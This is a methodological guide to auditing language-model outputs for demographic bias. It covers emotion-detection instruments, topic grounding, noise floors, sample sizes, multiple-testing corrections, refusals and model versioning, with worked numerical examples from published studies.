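*EmoAtlas* (Semeraro, Vilella and colleagues, 2025) reports that its program detected anger in online posts with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ChatGPT and 89.9% for BERT, a neural network that researchers train on labelled examples. Accuracy can overstate how well a program detects rare emotions. If one post in eight is angry, a program that never labels a post as angry is still 87.5% accurate.

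Aparecido, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) later tested how many emotional texts each instrument finds. For *Benchmarking Psychological Lexicons and Large Language Models for Emotion Detection*, they had a DeepSeek model write short news items in Brazilian Portuguese, each expressing one emotion very strongly. Public health was one of the six themes. EmoAtlas missed 94% of the sad texts and 98% of the disgusted ones. Mistral Small, a language model the researchers asked to name the emotions in each text, found 98% of the sad ones. But it also reported unintended emotions, such as anticipation in 61% of the texts written to express something else.

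EmoAtlas probably did poorly partly because the texts were only about 70 words long. Each might have ten emotion words, and with a 15% baseline, four of the ten would have to express sadness before z passed 1.96. The CDS essays are several times longer, so the program should miss less in them. It might also do better in English, because the Portuguese version relies on a translated lexicon.

An auditor who compares groups can tolerate some errors, but these errors shrink the measured gap. If the instrument has the same error rates in both groups, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the share of emotional texts it finds and the share of other texts it wrongly flags. Mistral found 99% of the texts expressing anticipation but also wrongly flagged many of the others, so a real gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 4. With EmoAtlas, a 10-point gap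 in sadness would appear as less than 1 point. An audit may therefore find no difference in tone because its instrument couldn't detect one.

Mistral's high detection rates should also be treated with some caution, because Aparecido and colleagues suspect that the two models learned similar conventions for expressing emotions. That would make it easy for one to recognise what the other wrote. Human readers might disagree with both models. The two models already come from different companies, so choosing a rater from another developer doesn't solve the problem.

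Trained classifiers can detect only the emotions in their training labels. GoEmotions, a common training set of about 58,000 Reddit comments, has labels for 27 emotions, but not for trust or anticipation. A classifier trained on it can't measure trust, the only emotion that Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella singled out as high.

None of these instruments measures support for vaccination. For example, a politician who is furious that people are refusing the vaccine supports it, but in an angry tone. Aparecido and colleagues used a collection of Brazilian politicians' posts in which annotators had labelled sentiment and position on vaccines separately. An auditor should also keep the two separate.

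### Errors that differ between groups

An instrument that makes more errors for one group than for another can produce a gap where none exists. Comparisons by religion are especially prone to this. A model writing as a religious persona may use the phrase "my faith" just to name the persona's religion, but a word list that links "faith" to trust counts it as a sign of emotion.

Suppose 40 texts each have 40 emotion words, of which 6 express trust. With a 15% baseline, z is 0. If each text also contains "my faith" three times, and each "faith" counts as a trust word, z for the whole group rises to about 6.9, well above the 4.74 in the CDS example, although the texts express no more trust than before.

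Lexicons can also rate the names of groups. Mohammad warns that some lexicons give certain demographic groups low positivity scores because the people who rated the words were prejudiced. If a lexicon rates one religion's name lower than another's, the same sentence about the vaccine gets a lower score when it mentions the first religion. Neural classifiers can learn similar associations. In *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, Plisiecki (2022) built a sentiment model that receives the emotional values and grammatical links of a text's words but not the words themselves, which significantly reduced biased predictions. A prejudiced emotional value for a group's name could still affect the result.

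A persona's education affects whether the model uses words that are on the word list. "Transient reactogenicity is common" and "Many people feel sick for a day" describe the same side effects, but "sick" is much more likely to be on the list. The plainer text would then seem more negative, and an auditor might conclude that the model frightens people with little schooling. City can have a similar effect if the persona in Rome gets some texts in Italian, since translated word lists contain errors.

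Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) collected emotional ratings of English words and reported differences by the raters' gender, age and education. A list with one average rating per word leaves out these differences, so a text that is neutral by those averages might not feel neutral to the readers it was written for.

A language model used as a rater may also react to the persona. If a text begins "As a Muslim woman", the rater might give it a higher fear score because it associates Muslim women with fear. The auditor should never show the rater the persona prompt, but the text itself can reveal the persona. To test for this bias, the auditor can swap only the religious label in a few hundred texts and have the model rate both versions. Any consistent difference comes from the rater, because the rest of the text is identical.

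Masking the religious labels, as for text distances, removes the most obvious errors. The auditor can then check the most frequent emotion words and remove those that don't fit, as Mohammad recommends for any use of a word list. In health texts, "positive" is probably one of them, because a positive test is usually bad news. "Faith" is harder to judge because "I have faith in my doctor" does express trust, so the auditor has to read the sentences before deciding.

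The auditor should also have people rate a sample of texts from every group, without seeing the persona prompts, and compare each group's average human rating with its average score from the instrument. Checking only the correlation between ratings and scores can miss an error that affects a whole group. For example, people might give the Christian and Hindu texts the same average trust rating of 0.4, while the instrument gives the Hindu texts 0.4 and the Christian texts 0.6. If the instrument adds 0.2 to every Christian text's score, the correlation within each group can be perfect even though the whole gap between the groups is an error.

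Using two instruments helps if they are likely to fail in different ways. VADER and EmoLex both ignore most context, so both may wrongly score "fight" as negative. A word list and a language model are a better pair. If the word list gives higher fear scores to the texts for Muslim personas and the language model doesn't, the auditor can find the words that produced the difference and read the sentences that contain them.

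## Measuring whether a text stays on its topic

A change of subject can look like a change of tone. Suppose a model writes about COVID-19 vaccination as a persona with no religion:

> The vaccine lowers the risk of severe illness. I trust the doctors who recommend it. Most side effects pass in a day or two.

It then writes as a Christian persona:

> Some people worry about the vaccine. My faith has taught me patience and hope. At church we pray for each other and find comfort.

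An auditor using an emotion word list would probably count more trust and joy in the Christian text, because it contains "faith", "hope" and "comfort". But those words are about church life. If the auditor scored only the one sentence about the vaccine, the single emotion word would be "worry". To notice this, the auditor has to measure topic grounding, which is how closely a text stays on the topic in its prompt.

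The subject can also shift when the person is a user. In an example from *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025), two users describe the same emotional experience. The reply to a woman from a Confucian culture draws more on culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focuses on solving the problem.

Some evidence suggests that auditors have mistaken effects of topic for effects of demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed Kearney and colleagues' questions after real users' earlier chatbot conversations. Recommended salaries differed by at most $883 between the most distinct groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation also predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did, which is stronger evidence than the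 salary gap because individuals always vary more than group averages. Some groups talk about certain topics more often, which can make an effect of topic look like an effect of group.

### The keyword test in CDS

Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella tested grounding with the word networks described earlier, in which a word's degree is the number of words linked to it. They ran the test separately for each model, each topic, and the opinions and reasoning summaries:

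1. Choose keywords from the prompt. For the vaccine topic they include "covid", "vaccine", "health" and "healthcare".
2. Build the word networks and record the degree of every content word.
3. Put the degrees of the keywords in one list and those of all other content words in another.
4. Compare the two lists with the Kruskal–Wallis test.
5. Check that the keywords are also among the most frequent words.

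The reasoning is that a text will connect "vaccine" to more words if it is about vaccines than if it mentions them only once.

The Kruskal–Wallis test replaces the degrees with ranks and measures how far apart the average ranks of the two lists are. Here is an invented network with three keywords and five other words:

| Word | Keyword | Degree | Rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| talk | no | 1 | 1 |
| patience | no | 2 | 2 |
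| trust | no | 3 | 3 |
| doctor | no | 4 | 4 |
| health | yes | 5 | 5 |
| covid | yes | 6 | 6 |
| family | no | 7 | 7 |
| vaccine | yes | 9 | 8 |

The test statistic is

$$H=\frac{12}{N(N+1)}\left(\frac{R_k^2}{n_k}+\frac{R_o^2}{n_o}\right)-3(N+1)$$

*N* is the total number of words. For the keywords (*k*) and the other words (*o*), *n* is the number of words in the group and *R* is the sum of their ranks. The keywords' ranks add up to 19 and the other words' to 17, so *H* is 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The keywords have the higher degree in 13 of the 15 possible pairs (87%), but this could easily be chance with only eight words.

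With ten times as many words in the same pattern, *H* would be about 30, but the keywords would still have the higher degree in 87% of pairs. A large *H* can therefore come from a large difference or from a large number of words.

Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella found that the keywords had different degrees from other words across the combinations they tested. They illustrated the frequency check with Claude Sonnet 4.5's vaccine texts, where the four keywords were among the most common words.

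### Why a significant result is weak evidence

Each model wrote about 2,500 vaccine texts. If each text contributed 100 content words to the test, three of them keywords, even a negligible difference would be statistically significant, such as a keyword having the higher degree in only 50.7% of pairs.

Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, recommends reporting an effect size alongside the p-value. One common measure for this test, epsilon-squared, divides *H* by *N* − 1. In her example, an *H* of 8.4 from 30 observations gives 0.29, which is large. The same *H* from 250,000 words would give 0.00003. But epsilon-squared is a poor choice when keywords are rare. If they make up 3% of the words, it can't exceed 0.09, even if every keyword has a higher degree than every other word.

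The share of pairs in which the keyword has the higher degree doesn't have this problem. Statisticians call it the probability of superiority, and 50% means no difference. Peres gives 56%, 64% and 71% as the usual thresholds for small, medium and large effects, though she warns that such labels don't show whether an effect matters in practice.

The test can also be significant when the keywords don't typically have more links. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated the two-group version of this rank test on pairs of skewed distributions. In one pair, the means and medians were equal and the standard deviations differed by 10%. With 1,000 values in each group, the test was significant 99% of the time. Degrees in word networks are strongly skewed too, because a few words have many links and most have one or two. For large samples, Fagerland recommends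 comparing means with a t-test, which also gives a confidence interval for the difference.

*H* does not indicate which group of words has the higher degree. For the reasoning summaries, the test was significant, but the median degree of the pooled keywords was lower than that of the other words. A reader who looked only at the p-values would have concluded that the keywords had more links. The lower median doesn't necessarily mean that the summaries were off topic. If "vaccine" has nine links and "covid", "health" and "healthcare" have one each, the keywords' median is 1 even though "vaccine" may be the most connected word in the text. The summaries also have to explain how the persona shaped the opinion, so words about the persona would naturally have more links. The researchers then compared each keyword separately with the other words.

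Even a clear result in the right direction may reflect repetition, because the keywords come from the prompt and a model that keeps restating its prompt will use them often. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella argue that degree captures connections rather than mere repetition. This is partly true, since repeating the same phrase adds no new links, but repeating a keyword in different phrases does. For example, a text could read, "My uncle mentions the vaccine at dinner. My priest avoids the vaccine. My neighbours argue about the vaccine." Each sentence gives "vaccine" a new link without giving any information about it. The frequency check can't help, because it measures repetition directly. Comparing each keyword with other words that occur equally often would be a fairer test.

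The researchers ran 152 tests, one for each combination of 19 models, four topics and two kinds of text, and didn't adjust the p-values for multiple testing. With samples this large, an adjustment would probably change little.

The researchers ran the test by model and topic, not by religion, sex, education or city, which is the main limitation for a demographic audit. If half of the Christian texts drifted to church life and the other texts stayed on vaccines, the pooled result could still be highly significant. An auditor could repeat the test for each group, but should then compare the probabilities of superiority, because *H* increases with the number of texts.

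In most of the article, Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella interpret a significant result narrowly, as showing only that the two sets of degrees differ in this kind of network. Elsewhere they treat significant keyword centrality as evidence that the texts embed the topic in a coherent structure. The test supports only the narrower interpretation.

### Scoring each text against the question

A grounding score for every text is more useful for comparing groups. Teachers have a similar problem with students who steer an essay towards a subject whose vocabulary they know. *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays* (Rei, 2016) describes an earlier method that calculates the cosine similarity between the word counts of an essay and its prompt. This method misses related words. For example, a sentence about fever after a second dose is on topic for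 a question about vaccines but may share no words with it. Neural embeddings should handle such sentences better.

*QuIM-RAG* (2025) describes another measure, answer relevance. A language model writes questions that the answer could be responding to, and a program averages their similarity to the original question. For the Christian text above, the model might write "How does your faith help you in difficult times?", which is very different from a question about vaccination.

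Similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) notes that many embeddings give high similarities even to random sentences, and that the generated questions are sometimes trivial or wrong. A score of 0.8 might therefore be low. This is less of a problem when comparing groups, because the same embedding scores them all, but the auditor still needs to know whether a gap of 0.02 is large. To see what an off-topic text gets, the auditor can score the CDS texts about the gender gap in science against the vaccine question. If those texts average 0.60 and the vaccine texts average 0.80, a gap of 0.02 is a tenth of that difference.

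The share of sentences on the topic is easier to understand. It is 100% for the first invented text and 33% for the Christian one. Rei also scores sentences individually, which shows where an essay goes off topic. The auditor needs a rule for which sentences count as on topic, and it shouldn't exclude a sentence just because it has religious content, since "Our pastor got the vaccine and told us why" is about the vaccine.

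A language model can label the sentences. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) has useful wording for the instructions because it separates topicality (whether a passage is about the whole query and not just one word of it) from coverage (how much of the passage is devoted to the query). But length can bias these judgements. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that summarising a passage consistently lowered the relevance models assigned to it, even though the meaning stayed the same. If a model writes shorter texts for personas with little schooling, a judge that rates whole texts might rate them less relevant just because they are shorter. Judging one sentence at a time should reduce this bias, though sentences also differ in length.

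### Measuring the pull of the persona

A text can leave its topic for many reasons, and an audit is mostly concerned with one of them, which is that the persona takes over. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, designed a measure for exactly this. They had GPT-4 write three sets of texts: some with a persona and a topic, some with the topic but only "a person" as the speaker, and some with the persona but no topic. They then found the words that best distinguish the last two sets and used the embeddings of those words to construct an axis from topic to persona. The score of the first set is

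$$E=\frac{c_{pt}-c_t}{c_p-c_t}$$

Each *c* is the average cosine similarity between the axis and one set of texts. The texts in a set have either both persona and topic (*pt*), topic only (*t*) or persona only (*p*). If these averages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, respectively, the score is 0.5, so the *pt* texts are halfway between an ordinary response to the topic and a text that is only about the persona.

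Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on 30 topics, each in a general and a specific version, with 100 texts per combination. In simulated forum posts, "Health" was the topic with the highest score. When they made the health topic more specific in steps, its score fell. The topic in CDS, managing discussions of healthcare and COVID vaccines, leaves more room for the persona than a question about whether to get a booster would.

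Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores in the forum posts, while men and women had low scores. The experiment had no personas defined by religion, education or city, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, includes the measure among its tests, but its rerun used GPT-3.5, which is even older.

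A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. With no topic in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a post as a woman delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The researchers found other gender stereotypes in the women's posts, despite their low scores. The score also becomes unstable when persona and topic are closely related. A text written as a nurse may be about patients and vaccines even when the prompt gives no topic, so the two ends of the scale almost coincide and a small random difference can change the score a lot.

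### Finding out what replaced the topic

A topic model can show which subjects a text covers instead of vaccines. It finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts and estimates how much of each text belongs to each set. A structural topic model can also relate these shares to a property of the texts. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for model-written responses about five US tourist destinations, using the city each response describes. An auditor could instead use the persona's city or religion and estimate, for example, that faith takes up 25% of the texts for Christian personas and 3% of the texts for personas with no religion.

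The auditor has to choose the number of topics and interpret each set of words. A set containing "faith", "church" and "protect" might cover both prayers and religious arguments for vaccination, so the auditor still has to read some of the texts.

When the model writes about a person, the auditor can keep the source material fixed. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) counts themes in summaries of people's life stories, with and without their demographics in the prompt. Without the demographics, summaries of Black people's stories had more themes of faith, which matches what those people reported about their religion. Adding the demographics led the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to identify "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, a shift that came from the model because the stories were the same. An auditor could have a model summarize a patient's history with and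 without the patient's religion in the prompt, and check whether including it moves the summary from symptoms to beliefs.

### Counting medical points

A text can mention vaccines in every sentence and still be useless to someone deciding whether to get one. For prompts that ask for health advice, the auditor can write a list of points with a doctor and count how many each text covers. A short list might be:

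- The vaccine reduces the risk of severe illness.
- Common side effects usually pass within a few days.
- Serious side effects are rare but possible.
- Some people should talk to a doctor first.
- Protection fades over time.

The first invented text covers two of the five points, and the Christian one covers none. Reporting each point separately matters because two groups can have the same average while one hears mostly about benefits and the other mostly about side effects. This measure doesn't suit the vaccine texts in CDS, since a good answer about how to handle discussions doesn't need to contain any of the five points.

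### What to report for each group

The results for two groups of personas might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | No religion | Christian |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences about the vaccine | 90% | 70% |
| Texts with less than half their sentences about it | 2% | 15% |
| Medical points covered, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Trust words among emotion words, whole text | 20% | 26% |
| Trust words among emotion words, vaccine sentences only | 20% | 20% |

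The Christian texts contain more trust words, but the whole difference comes from sentences that are not about the vaccine. The model changed the subject in part of the text but kept nearly all of the medical content and the same tone about the vaccine. A devout speaker may well talk about church, but a user who asked about side effects probably wants the text to stay on that topic.

The second row is needed because an average of 70% could mean that every text goes slightly off topic or that a few are entirely off topic. The auditor should report these figures for each model, with margins of error, and say what the off-topic sentences are about. The sentence labels need the same human check as tone scores, because a program that doesn't count "Our pastor got the vaccine" as on topic will understate how well the Christian texts stay on topic.

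## Separating an attribute's effect from chance

A model writes a different text each time it gets the same prompt, so two groups of texts will almost never have exactly the same average tone or share of sentences on the topic. Suppose the vaccine texts for Muslim personas score 0.03 higher for trust than those for Hindu personas. Before attributing this to religion, the auditor has to know the noise floor, which is how large a difference would appear if the religion stayed the same.

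### Running the same prompt again

To estimate how much texts differ by chance, an auditor can send one prompt many times, divide the texts into two sets at random, and compare the sets as if they came from different groups. Repeating the split shows how large the difference can be.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor for medical decisions, meaning how often a model's decisions change when the prompt stays the same. Models read 16 invented cases and made six yes-or-no decisions about each, such as whether to admit the patient. The main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and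 neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each model and outcome.

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when the patient's group changes. As Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the expected flip rate is

$$d=\frac{f_0+f_1}{2}+(p_1-p_0)^2$$

Here *p* is a group's probability of a "yes", and *f* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) is its floor. If a model recommends the vaccine to 70% of Hindu users and 80% of Muslim users, the floors are 42% and 32%, and the expected flip rate is 38%. The gap of 10 percentage points puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor. The flip rate is also below the Hindu floor, so an auditor who measured only that floor might conclude that religion makes no difference. Comparing 70% with 80% directly avoids the problem because it keeps the direction of the changes.

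Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the noise. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same prompt, but a model on a commercial service still did so in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of 0 also changes what the audit measures. If a model has a 51% chance of answering "yes" for one persona and 49% for another, at temperature 0 it will always answer "yes" for the first and never for the second. If the chances are 95% and 55%, it will answer "yes" for both, and the audit will miss the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

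Some effects are much larger than chance variation. When Tonneau and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompts five times, the differences between kinds of demographic cue were 5 to 18 times as large as the variation between runs.

But repeating the same prompt may not be a sufficient control, because almost any edit can change a model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while only paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. Another experiment edited either the patient's gender or the writing style of medical cases. The effect exceeded the noise from rerunning the prompt in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text.

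Comparing attribute swaps with paraphrases is a strict test, because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly. The comparison can also miss a small effect that always goes in the same direction. When Yang and colleagues had a model classify biographies as those of professors or nurses, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but the model's probabilities moved consistently towards "nurse" for women. An auditor should therefore test the average direction of an effect as well as the number of changed answers.

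### How many texts a difference needs

Suppose the trust scores have a standard deviation *s* of 0.20 in both groups, and the groups' averages differ by 0.03. The standard error shows how much that difference would typically vary if the auditor generated new texts:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

With 625 texts in each group, the number CDS has for each sex per model, the standard error is about 0.011. The 95% confidence interval for a difference of 0.03 is then 0.008 to 0.052 (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 texts in each group, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval runs from −0.048 to 0.108, so the same difference could easily be noise, or the real gap could be three times as large.

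Small audits also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true difference is 0.03, an audit with 50 texts per group will find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 0.078, more than two and a half times the true one.

Before starting, the auditor can calculate the smallest difference that the audit would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. That difference is 0.11 with 50 texts per group and 0.032 with 625. Detecting a difference of 0.03 as reliably would take about 700 texts per group.

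### Separating the sources of variation

Trust scores also vary because questions and models differ. A simple regression model adds up these influences:

$$y=\mu+\text{sex}+\text{education}+\text{religion}+\text{city}+\text{question}+\text{model}+\varepsilon$$

The score *y* of a text is the overall average μ, plus separate amounts for each attribute, the question and the language model that wrote the text, plus random variation ε. The regression estimates all these amounts together.

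This equation assumes that religion makes the same difference in every city. Adding an interaction between religion and city removes that assumption. If texts for Muslim personas score 0.06 higher than texts for Hindu personas in Rome and the same in Mumbai, the interaction is 0.06, the difference between those two gaps.

Interactions, such as a difference in religion's effect between Rome and Mumbai, are harder to detect than average effects because each city has only some of the texts. If the 625 texts for each religion are split equally between the two cities, the standard error is about 0.011 for religion's average effect and 0.023 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many texts.

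Pairing helps control for variation between questions. A question about deaths from COVID-19 will probably get gloomier texts than one about booking an appointment, whatever the persona's religion. If both personas answer the same questions, the auditor can subtract one persona's score from the other's for each question, which cancels out the gloominess common to both.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Suppose the standard deviation between questions is 0.15 and the total is still 0.20. With 50 questions and one text per persona for each, pairing reduces the standard error from 0.04 to 0.026. With four texts per persona for each question, it falls to 0.013, and a difference of 0.03 becomes significant with 200 texts per group. This assumes that religion has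 the same effect on every question. If it doesn't, generating more texts per question will not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

The extra texts bring diminishing returns for the same reason. In an example by Miller with yes-or-no answers, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, new questions are a better use of the budget.

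### Counting the tests

An auditor who tests the effect of four attributes on eight emotions in 19 models runs 608 tests. If no attribute had any effect, about 30 tests would be significant at the 5% level. The total is higher if an attribute needs more than one test. Comparing six religions in pairs, for example, takes 15 tests for each emotion in each model.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. For 608 tests, the threshold becomes a p-value of about 0.00008. The difference of 0.03 with 625 texts per group has a p-value of 0.008, so it is not significant after the correction. The difference would have to be about 0.045 to be significant.

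Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It allows some false positives but keeps their expected share among the significant results below 5%. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a higher limit than the one before. The last p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Here is an example with five tests:

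| p-value | Bonferroni limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction leaves two results significant, while controlling the false discovery rate leaves four. This looser method suits a broad search for effects that the auditor will test again with new texts. The Bonferroni correction is better when even one false accusation of bias would do harm.

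Whether a difference counts as significant also depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared how 24 configurations of 17 models treated patients of different races and sexes. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correcting for the false discovery rate across the whole study. When the researchers corrected within sets of seven comparisons for the same model and outcome, six remained significant. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

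A hospital running one of those models has reason to use the narrower correction, while someone asking about language models in general should use the wider one. The auditor should choose before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the correction that gives the answer they prefer.

### Significant does not mean important

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) sent 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model assessed every X-ray with the same invented patient history and each of 12 descriptions, for a total of 25,380 assessments. Ten descriptions combined a race or ethnicity with a sex, one gave both as "Not stated", and one left the fields out.

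All three models showed racial differences that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five main outcomes. The largest difference on any categorical scale was in Claude's prognoses, which range from 1 (excellent) to 5 (hopeless) and were 0.055 points worse for Black patients than for White patients. That difference is nearly eight times its standard error, so it would remain significant after a much stricter correction. None of the models showed a significant interaction between race and sex.

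Saravi and colleagues describe such shifts as too small for a clinician to notice in an individual recommendation. But the models answered in whole categories, so the average shift of 0.055 came from some patients' prognoses changing by at least one category. If every change was one category, about 55 more patients in every 1,000 got a worse prognosis than got a better one. Whether this matters depends on what a dentist does differently for a "fair" prognosis than for a "good" one. The audit didn't measure that, and it had no correct prognoses to compare the models' answers with.

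The choice of model mattered far more than race. When race and sex were "Not stated", Gemini diagnosed impacted teeth in 85% of the X-rays and Claude in 3%.

The audit never ran the same prompt twice, so we don't know how many answers would have changed by chance. GPT-5.4 changed its stated confidence in 46% of cases when the prompt gave a race and sex instead of "Not stated". But simply removing the two "Not stated" fields changed the confidence for 52% of the X-rays, so the 46% isn't good evidence that the model responded to race or sex. The average differences between races are more reliable than these counts, because random changes tend to cancel out over 705 X-rays.

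An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of the number of texts. In the trust example, the difference of 0.03 is 0.15 standard deviations whether there are 50 texts or 625. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability of superiority is 54%, just below the usual threshold for a small effect.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that an attribute has no effect. To test whether any effect is negligible, an auditor can use an equivalence test, which involves setting a margin within which a difference would be unimportant and checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. In the pain audit, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale of 0 to 10, and nearly all of those from the larger set of cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker. In their first experiment,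 Young and Matthews found no significant difference but couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

### Texts that are not independent

All these calculations give wrong results if one text influences another. Harada (2026), in *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play fictional people with symptoms and choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. Two prompts described the same person, one in a paragraph and the other in a list. When the model answered both prompts in one batch, it chose the same action for both in all 40 cases. When it answered them separately, the actions differed in 0%, 8.3% and 45.8% of cases in three repetitions of 24 cases each.

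Harada's explanation is that the model's context included its earlier answers from the batch, so it could copy them. An auditor who put a Hindu and a Muslim persona in one conversation could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that religion has no effect. Each prompt needs its own call, with no earlier prompts or answers in it.

The separate runs also varied a lot, and Harada kept no request logs that might explain why. In a more careful repetition with 8 to 10 runs per prompt, the two versions disagreed about 80% of the time. Much of this disagreement was noise. The most common action for a case appeared in only 37% to 57% of runs of the same prompt, so two such runs must have disagreed at least 43% of the time.

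Texts from separate calls can still resemble one another if they share a persona. Suppose the 625 Muslim texts come from 25 personas with 25 texts each, and so do the Hindu texts. One persona might be a frightened widower and another a cheerful nurse, and each would affect all 25 of its texts. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

$$\mathrm{DE}=1+(k-1)\rho$$

Here *k* is the number of texts per persona and ρ is the correlation between texts from the same persona. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 5.8, so 625 texts carry as much information as 108 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.027, so the difference of 0.03 is no longer significant.

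Testing only one name per group can mislead in the same way as testing only one persona. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The researchers had used two names for White men, and the other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of his name for an effect of race.

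Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. One remedy is to draw whole personas or questions at random, each with all its texts, recalculate the difference, and repeat thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a more accurate standard error.

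Generating more texts per question can't make up for having too few questions. Young and Matthews's first set had only six cases. If religion or race had no effect, all six differences would still go in the same direction in 2 of 64 equally likely patterns, so their test could never give a p-value below 0.031. This is too high to remain significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

Ignoring these groupings can also hide an effect when both groups answer the same questions or assess the same X-rays, because the analysis no longer compares paired answers. In the dental audit, the analysis that accounted for which answers came from the same X-ray found that Gemini tended to recommend slightly less invasive treatment for women, but the tests that ignored this grouping did not.

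### Refusals and discarded texts

Missing texts can also create a difference. Suppose a model would write 700 favourable and 300 unfavourable texts about the vaccine for each of two religions, but refuses to write 100 of the unfavourable ones for Muslim personas. The favourable share of the remaining texts is 78% for Muslims and 70% for Hindus, although the refusals are the only real difference.

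The auditor can calculate the Muslim share twice, counting every missing text first as unfavourable and then as favourable, which gives 70% and 80%. Because the lower figure equals the Hindu share, the auditor can't conclude that the opinions differ, but should still report the 10% refusal rate as a separate difference.

GPT-5.4 declined to give an assessment in 227 of its 8,460 dental calls (2.7%). The refusal rate varied widely with the X-ray, from 0.1% where deep decay was the main problem to 14.2% where experts had marked no disease. It didn't differ significantly by race or sex, so the refusals are unlikely to have distorted the comparison of races.

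Young and Matthews had 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, mostly because models used up their output limit on reasoning before answering. They tested whether these failures depended on the patient's identity by reshuffling the failures among the identities within each case. They found no sign of such a link, though with so few failures the test could have detected only a large imbalance.

### Models that change during or after the audit

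Companies can update a model without changing its name. If an auditor generates the texts for Hindu personas in March and those for Muslim personas in April, an update between the two will look like an effect of religion. The auditor can prevent this by running the prompts for both groups in random order over the same days. Even then, the system behind the name may vary between calls. During 400 calls to one hosted model, Bellibatlu and colleagues received 48 different identifiers for the system configuration.

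Saravi and colleagues made all their calls within four days and recorded the model version for each. Young and Matthews also kept each model with a single hosting company where they could, and saved the time of each request in their main study. These records don't make it possible to rerun the tests on a model that its developer has withdrawn. Results from open models are easier to reproduce because anyone can keep a copy of the model.

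### The minimum an audit should report

- The full prompts, the exact model versions, the providers, the temperature and the dates of the calls.
- The number of personas, questions and texts in each group, and whether every text came from a separate call.
- The noise floor for each outcome, measured with repeated prompts for both groups, and the effect of harmless rewordings.
- The size and direction of each difference, with a confidence interval that accounts for texts sharing a persona or question, for each model separately.
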